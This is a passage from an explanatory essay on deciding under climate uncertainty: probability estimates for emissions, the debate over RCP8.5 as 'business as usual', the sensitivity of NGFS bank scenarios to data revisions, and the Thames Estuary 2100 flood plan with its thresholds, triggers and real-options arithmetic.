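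Grübler and Nakićenović's distinction between natural and social systems looks strongest when emissions are compared with climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC does give likelihoods for climate sensitivity, and in 2021 it judged the figure "likely" (at least a two-in-three chance) to be between 2.5 and 4°C.

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakićenović and colleagues, 2004) describes one way to obtain such odds. Researchers simulated the period since 1856 in a simple climate model, using different climate sensitivities, and checked which ones reproduced the measured temperatures. They could do so because the physics stays the same. Forecasters can also test the resulting projections. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) does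 this by withholding the most recent temperatures from the model and comparing its projections with them.

No similar constant determines how much coal people will burn. Lempert and colleagues note that the 20th century differed in important ways from the 19th, and that decision-makers may reasonably expect the 21st to differ from the 20th. If it does, a probability distribution fitted to the past would miss the trend breaks that matter most.

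Still, the difference is one of degree. Forecasters routinely publish probabilities for population and economic growth, which are social quantities, although they do much worse with new technology. Probabilities for physical quantities also involve more judgement than they may seem to. *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy* (2014) argues that climate scientists use their computers to run ever more detailed models instead of varying the models' assumptions, which leaves them little but intuition when asked for a range.

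When knowledge is poor, forecasters can give a wider range of outcomes, but experts may still disagree about which model to use. Lempert and colleagues regard such disagreement as deep uncertainty and prefer to test policies against many futures, as water planners on the Colorado River later did. Analysts can do this without agreeing on the probability of any scenario.

The IPCC also had an institutional reason for not assigning probabilities. Its lead authors unanimously held that no method of assigning them to a 100-year climate forecast was sufficiently accepted and documented to pass review. That is a good reason for a body that works by consensus, but it does not apply to individual researchers, and several groups have since published probabilities.

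### Odds from models and from experts

In 2008, van Vuuren and colleagues took a middle course by estimating probabilities for emissions within each of the IPCC's storylines but not for the storylines themselves. They ran an energy model 750 times, drawing growth rates, oil resources and other inputs from ranges that suited each storyline. The COVID-19 modellers later treated their scenarios the same way.

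In *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions*, Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2022) fitted a simple model of population, economic output and energy technology to two centuries of data. They allowed for existing climate policies but no new ones. Their model includes coal, a cleaner fossil fuel that stands for oil and gas, and a zero-carbon technology that gradually replaces both.

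Other researchers surveyed experts. For *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) showed 44 experts pairs of ranges for emissions in 2100 and asked how much more likely one range was than the other. They used pairs because people who judge each range separately often give probabilities that add up to more than 100%, as delegates to the 2015 Paris climate conference had done. They asked the experts to assume that climate policies would be "mild, at best".

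Resources for the Future, an American research institute, combined experts' forecasts of population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output into 10,000 equally likely paths. Unlike the other three, this exercise allowed for new climate policies. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues report the results and run the paths through a simple climate model in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024).

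| | New climate policy? | Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Total emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Van Vuuren and colleagues** (energy model) | No | – | 2,900 to 9,200 over the century |
| **Ho and colleagues** (expert survey) | Mild at best | median 54 | – |
| **Srikrishnan and colleagues** (statistical model) | No | – | median 2,200 for 2020–2100, 90% range 1,500 to 3,000 |
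| **Resources for the Future** (expert forecasts) | Yes | median 17 | median 2,490 for 2020–2100 |

The typical expert in the survey expected emissions in 2100 to be about 40% higher than now, while the median of the Resources for the Future paths is less than half the present level. Much of that gap comes from the different policy assumptions rather than from disagreement.

The survey and the statistical model, however, made similar assumptions about policy. If emissions rose steadily from 38 billion tonnes to the survey's 54 billion, they would total about 3,700 billion tonnes by 2100, well above the top of the model's 90% range. The top of that range is roughly what the world would emit if emissions stayed at today's level. The two methods disagree even though Srikrishnan and colleagues used the survey's results as one of their inputs.

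Neither result is easy to trust. Srikrishnan and colleagues found that the top of their range varies between 2,600 and 3,400 billion tonnes depending on how much fossil fuel is assumed to be left in the ground, and published estimates of that amount vary widely. They also fitted the model to data from before 1900 and used it to project the next 120 years. The projected ranges were much too wide after 1950, yet the model failed to reproduce the rapid growth in emissions after 2000.

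Ho and colleagues excluded six experts for inconsistent answers. The remaining 38 still disagreed widely, though they clearly did not consider all emission levels equally likely. Two-thirds of the participants had worked on the latest scenarios, and everyone saw a chart of those scenarios while answering, so the survey may partly reflect the views of the people who created them. *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy* recommends group sessions lasting several days, in which experts question one another's reasoning, because their probabilities can change a great deal during the sessions.

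The estimated range also depends on when a study was done. Most of the 2008 range lies above the 2022 one, even after subtracting what the world emitted between 2000 and 2019. Neither study assumed new policies, but the later one had data from years when earlier policies and cleaner technology had begun to slow emissions.

### How the highest scenario became "business as usual"

After 2010, climate modellers replaced the IPCC's scenarios with four "representative concentration pathways". The highest, RCP8.5, is named after its radiative forcing in 2100, which is 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating compared with pre-industrial times. In *Probabilistic scenario analysis*, van Vuuren and Riahi summarise it as a world of 12 billion people that turns back to coal.

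Its developers chose it to represent the top tenth of the scenarios published by 2007. This did not mean that it had a 10% chance of happening, since nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely. The IPCC had warned against the same mistake in 2000, noting that some emission levels might appear often in the literature only because many studies had used the same earlier scenario as a reference.

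Many researchers nonetheless used RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more about the climate. Although RCP8.5 assumes no climate policy, it isn't necessarily the most likely outcome without one. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this use of RCP8.5 in *Nature*, arguing that the scenario needed implausible growth in coal use and that the International Energy Agency's projections were already well below it.

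Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year, arguing that it had tracked recent emissions closely and remained useful until mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match came from differences in estimates of land-use emissions, not from fossil fuels. Schwalm and colleagues also valued the scenario as a test of extreme risk later in the century, which is compatible with calling it unlikely.

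Sarofim and colleagues found that only three of the 10,000 Resources for the Future paths (0.03%) have higher emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. They put the chance that forcing exceeds 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 higher, at 0.5%, because warming may cause land and oceans to absorb less carbon dioxide, or add methane to the air. That chance rises to 7% by 2150 and 20% by 2300. A planner who assumed that the top tenth of scenarios had a 10% chance of occurring would have overestimated the risk in 2100 twentyfold. The smallest of these figures are not very reliable, because they depend on the extreme tails of the experts' forecasts.

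Even a 0.5% chance that forcing will exceed 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 can justify action. Spending $1 million to protect a port from a loss that would occur only in that case is worthwhile if the loss would be more than $200 million. Sarofim and colleagues also favour continuing to run the scenario because it shows how damage grows across a wide range of temperatures and can stand in for the climate after 2100, which most model runs don't cover.

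In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of scenarios such as RCP8.5 as "low", citing developments in the energy sector. The organisers of the newest scenario set, for the international modelling project CMIP7, then planned to lower its top scenario to "possibly near 7" watts per square metre. Sarofim and colleagues estimate the chance of exceeding that level in 2100 at about 7%. The organisers had to judge what was likely to make this change, even though they did not have to publish a probability. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) still uses the old label "business as usual" for scenarios without climate policy from the set that succeeded RCP8.5.

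### Scenarios for banks

Banks and their supervisors use climate scenarios over much shorter periods. Most take them from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group led by central banks. The NGFS publishes projections of energy use, carbon prices, economic output and much else under different climate policies, and revises them roughly once a year.

*How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?* (Pui, Werner and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, compares 254 variables across four of these releases, five scenarios and three models. It measures how much each projection changes with the scenario, the model and revisions to the starting figures.

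From 2020 to 2025, uncertainty about the starting figures exceeded the differences between scenarios for nearly 80% of the variables, and was at least twenty times as large for about a fifth of the variables. For example, a country's coal use might rise by 1% over five years in one scenario and fall by 3% in another. If a later release revises the first year's figure by 10%, a bank's results will depend more on which release it used than on which climate policy it assumed.

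This is partly to be expected, because five years is little time for different policies to take effect. Over the period to 2050, the starting figures outweighed the scenarios for only 23% of the variables, but changes that the modellers made between releases still mattered more than the choice of scenario for nearly half of the variables. Pui and colleagues compared the projections with one another, not with what happened, so their results cannot show which release was most accurate.

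A bank testing loans that fall due within five years would therefore gain little from more accurate probabilities for the scenarios. It would do better to check the scenarios' starting figures against current data and repeat the test with an earlier release. If different loans look risky under the two releases, the results reflect the data more than climate policy.

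## The Thames Estuary flood plan: decisions tied to measured triggers

A city has to choose a flood barrier decades before anyone knows how high the sea will be, whereas a bank can repeat a climate test whenever new scenarios come out. London responded to the 1953 North Sea flood in the Thames Estuary with the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a conference paper on what should follow the Barrier, notes that planning and building the Barrier and its associated walls took 30 years.

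In 2021 the IPCC projected that the world's average sea level would likely be 0.28 to 0.55 metres higher in 2100 than around 2005 if emissions were very low, and 0.63 to 1.01 metres higher if they were very high. These ranges include only processes that scientists understand fairly well. Parts of the Antarctic ice sheet might collapse and raise the sea much faster, but the IPCC had low confidence in the models of such a collapse. It therefore gave no likelihood for the highest rises, and said only that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 could not be ruled out because of "deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". If the sea rose steadily from 2 to 5 metres between those dates, it would rise by 1.8 metres in the 30 years it took to replace a barrier.

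British projections follow the same pattern. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) describes a study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects a sea-level rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. In the study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", ice sheets become unstable and the rise exceeds 15 metres by 2300.

### Starting from the defences

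The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its first Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, explain that the planners began with the defences and asked how much water would defeat them, much as the Colorado analysts looked for the flows at which their plan failed. They found four thresholds:

1. The existing walls and embankments reach their limit.
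2. The Barrier can no longer stop a storm tide that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year.
3. The Barrier reaches its engineering limit, even with modifications.
4. Mean sea level is 5 metres higher, and people might have to leave parts of London.

The planners then looked for measures to deal with each threshold and combined them into routes. They treated a 90 cm rise in extreme water levels by 2100 as most likely and at first tested the routes against a worst case of 4.2 metres. Later modelling lowered the worst case to 2.7 metres, but this did not change their recommendations for the near future.

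The walls upstream of the Thames Barrier hold back ordinary high tides, and the Environment Agency closes the Barrier's gates when it expects a tide to top those walls. As the sea rises, the agency will have to close the gates more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and shipping. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's review of the plan's first decade, sets the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. The Barrier can become inadequate because it is too low for the worst storms or because it closes too often. Higher walls upstream help with the second problem because the gates can stay open for more tides.

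The table compares the dates in the 2012 plan with those in the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, which describes the current plan.

| Step | Extra height | Date in 2012 | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raise downstream defences** | 30 to 60 cm | 2040 | 2040 |
| **Raise upstream defences** | about 50 cm | 2065 | 2050 |
| **Choose the Barrier's successor** | – | 2050 | 2040 |
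| **Have the successor working** | – | 2070 | 2070 |
| **Raise downstream defences again** | 100 to 150 cm more | 2070 | 2070 |
| **Raise upstream defences again** | up to 50 cm more | 2100 | 2090 |

The "successor" could be an improved version of the existing Barrier, with or without four marshes set aside to store floodwater, or a new barrier further downstream at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. The agency finds the balance of costs and benefits very similar for all these options. It has also considered barriers with locks for ships and a second set of gates, which could close on many ordinary high tides. The agency cannot yet justify the cost of such a barrier, but expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses first.

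### Counting back to a decision

If projections change, the agency changes the dates but not the heights. Suppose a barrier can cope with another 60 cm of sea-level rise from 2026, and planning and building its replacement take 30 years.

| | Slow rise (6 mm a year) | Fast rise (15 mm a year) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sea reaches the threshold** | 2126 | 2066 |
| **Latest date to decide** | 2096 | 2036 |
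| **Rise by the date of decision** | 42 cm | 15 cm |

Engineers can know the 60 cm quite accurately and still be 60 years apart on the date of the decision. The last row gives the trigger, the value of a signpost at which action has to start:

trigger = threshold − (rate of rise × time needed to build).

A fixed water level is therefore a poor trigger. A city that waited for 42 cm when the sea was rising fast would decide in 2054 and get its barrier in 2084, 18 years late. Planners have to watch the rate as well as the level. They can also shorten the building time by buying the land and finishing the design in advance. If that cut the 30 years to 20, the city could wait until 2046 to decide, even with the sea rising fast.

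Defence planners had used signposts to tell them when to review a plan, and the Thames planners also worked out in advance what to do next. They track ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and the number of people at risk. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, they review the evidence every five years and update the plan every ten.

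### One uncertain century as a series of branches

Nobody can give accepted probabilities for the sea level in 2126, but the Thames planners don't need them yet. At each review, they ask whether the water could reach the next threshold before they could finish preparing for it. If it could, they choose from measures they have already studied. If not, they carry on. The plan treats the century as a series of branching points where the options are known in advance but the timing depends on the sea level.

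The odds at each branching point may still be deeply uncertain, though questions about the next 30 years are easier to answer than questions about the next hundred. Triggers help planners decide when to build much more than how high to build, because a barrier that opens in 2070 may have to last until 2170, and its designers need some view of the sea level then.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out a general version of the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, with the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as their example. In outline, planners:

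1. describe the system, their goals and the uncertainties, and find where present policy could fail;
2. list possible actions and find each one's "adaptation tipping point", the conditions in which it no longer meets the goals;
3. use scenarios to estimate the earliest and latest dates at which those conditions might arrive;
4. draw a map of the possible sequences, with a change to another action before each tipping point;
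5. choose a preferred sequence, add measures that keep the others open, and set signposts and triggers;
6. take the first actions and keep watching.

The result looks like an underground railway map. Each line is an action and ends at that action's tipping point, and the stations show where planners can switch to another action. Scenarios matter mainly in the third step, where they supply a range of dates without probabilities. If a new projection comes out, planners can change the dates and keep most of the map.

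### Paying to be able to wait

The map shows which choices remain open, but not how much to pay to keep them open. Economists can estimate that with real options analysis. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy shares later at a fixed price, and people pay for that right. Planners can value the right to build later in the same way.

Reeder and Ranger mention a sea wall with larger foundations than it needs, so that engineers can raise it later instead of replacing it. Suppose the costs are as follows, in millions of pounds, with later payments converted into today's money.

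| | Slow rise | Fast rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Low wall, replaced if necessary** | 100 | 250 |
| **Low wall on large foundations, raised if necessary** | 120 | 190 |
| **High wall now** | 180 | 180 |

Let *q* be the probability of a fast rise. In millions, the expected costs are 100 + 150*q* for the plain low wall, 120 + 70*q* for the low wall on large foundations, and 180 for the high wall. If *q* is 50%, these come to 175, 155 and 180, so the larger foundations produce an expected net saving of 20 million over the plain low wall.

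A full calculation needs both *q* and the probability of learning in time which rise is under way. The IPCC declined to give such probabilities for the upper end of sea-level rise. But the wall on large foundations is cheapest whenever *q* is between 25% and 86%, so advisers who disagree widely about *q* can still choose it. It is also the choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 20 million, compared with 70 million for the plain low wall and 80 million for the high one. Real options analysis becomes hard to use when the advisers' estimates of *q* fall on both sides of one of those limits, as they might if some advisers thought a fast rise very unlikely.

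A government that puts off building a new £20 billion barrier for ten years saves about £5.8 billion in today's money, at an interest rate of 3.5%. If a flood of central London would cost £100 billion, the delay is worthwhile only if it raises the annual chance of that flood by less than about 0.6 percentage points. The chance of a storm tide too high for the Thames Barrier is now about 0.1% a year, so the government could accept a considerable increase on financial grounds alone. Londoners might not accept that increase, because the £100 billion doesn't account for deaths.

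### How the dates moved

The 2021 review found that the sea at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The agency decided to base its dates on the highest of the Met Office's 2018 scenarios, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and to test the plan against others.

The updated plan followed in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists two large changes, both in the table above: upstream defences must be raised 15 years sooner, and the Barrier's successor must be chosen ten years sooner. The upstream date moved partly because of the higher projection and partly because the agency had revised its estimate of present high tides upwards. The choice of successor moved because the planners now allow 30 years instead of 20 between choosing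 the new or improved barrier and using it. That barrier is still due in 2070.

The 2023 dates may already be outdated. In August 2026 the agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review. That month the *Financial Times* reported that senior officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to a summary of the report by the Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, the gates are closing more often than expected, and a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* had put the cost of the whole programme to 2100, including a replacement for the Barrier, at £16.2 billion.

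Counting back 30 years puts the decision in 2030 if the starting point is 2060, ten years before the official date, and in 2020 if it is 2050. The agency has not announced a new date and says it is "actively assessing options", including upgrading or replacing the Barrier.

### Noisy measurements and late warnings

The number of closures is a hard signpost to interpret because the agency closes the Barrier for river flooding as well as high tides. In the year from mid-2013, it closed the Barrier 50 times. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) reports that Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, called for a review of the city's defences. It also reports that, of the first 43 closures that year, 38 were to reduce river flooding after heavy rain and five were because of tides. In most years the agency has closed the gates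 five times or fewer, and in 2021 it found no statistically significant increase in closures.

The limit of 50 is an average, which protects planners from false alarms like that one but also delays real ones. If closures jumped from 6 a year to 60 and stayed there, a ten-year average would take nine years to pass 50. The agency's own decisions also affect the number of closures. It plans to stop using the Barrier against river floods by 2035, which will reduce closures but increase the risk of flooding in parts of west London.

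Officials now expect 50 closures a year by 2035, according to the *Financial Times* report. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* puts the average since the mid-2000s at six or seven, so closures would have to rise nearly eightfold. That is possible, because a small rise in the sea can lift many ordinary tides to the level at which the gates close. Such a fast increase would leave very little time for planners who waited for a clear trend in the closures themselves.

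Sea level is a steadier measurement, but it may also give warning too late. Suppose that in two possible futures the sea is now rising by 4 mm a year. In one, the annual rise grows by 0.05 mm each year, and in the other by 0.2 mm. After ten years the two sea levels differ by less than 1 cm. In the faster future, the water reaches the 60 cm threshold after 60 years, so a city that needs 30 years to build a barrier must decide after 30. If its planners assume at each review that the current rate will continue, and act when the threshold seems 30 years away, they will decide about five years late. The barrier will be finished when the sea is already 9 cm above the threshold.

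The agency's use of a high scenario gives some protection against this mistake. In its 2021 review, the agency observed that the sea was rising about as fast as in that scenario, and rightly warned against assuming this would continue. To reach 1.15 metres by 2100, the sea at Southend would have to rise by an average of 13 mm a year after 2018, more than three times the recent rate. The IPCC's central projections for the lowest and highest emissions differ by only about 5 cm in 2050, but by nearly 40 cm in 2100. A tide gauge therefore cannot show for decades which projection the world is following. Measurements of the Antarctic glaciers might give earlier warning of the worst case.

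### Closed options and missed deadlines

Planners can lose an option while they wait to see whether they need it. A new barrier needs land on both banks, and the agency wants to secure that land by 2050. Until it chooses a design, it needs rights to the land for every design under consideration, in an area where demand for land is very high. A housing estate built at Long Reach could rule out a barrier there long before any measurements showed that one was needed.

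The defences may also make it harder to change the plan later. The number of homes in the plan area grew by 17% between 2009 and the 2021 review. Some of the new homes would probably have been built anyway, but people build more readily on land they expect the government to protect. If the sea approached the 5-metre threshold, each extra home would make a retreat more expensive.

Even a clear trigger is useful only if somebody acts on it. The agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In London, an 1879 act lets the agency enforce maintenance and recover the cost from the owner, but it has no express power to do so outside London. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, reports doubts inside the agency about whether it can get enough landowners to cooperate in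 raising the upstream walls. Nobody has yet arranged the £20 billion for a new barrier.

Deciding to build the first Barrier took much longer than building it. The 1953 flood was a clear trigger, yet the authorities did not choose a site until the late 1960s and started work only in 1974, 21 years after the flood. The Barrier was usable about eight years later. Parliament could shorten the wait next time by passing a law that releases money when a measurement reaches a set value. Ministers would first have to agree on the value, and a later Parliament could repeal the law.
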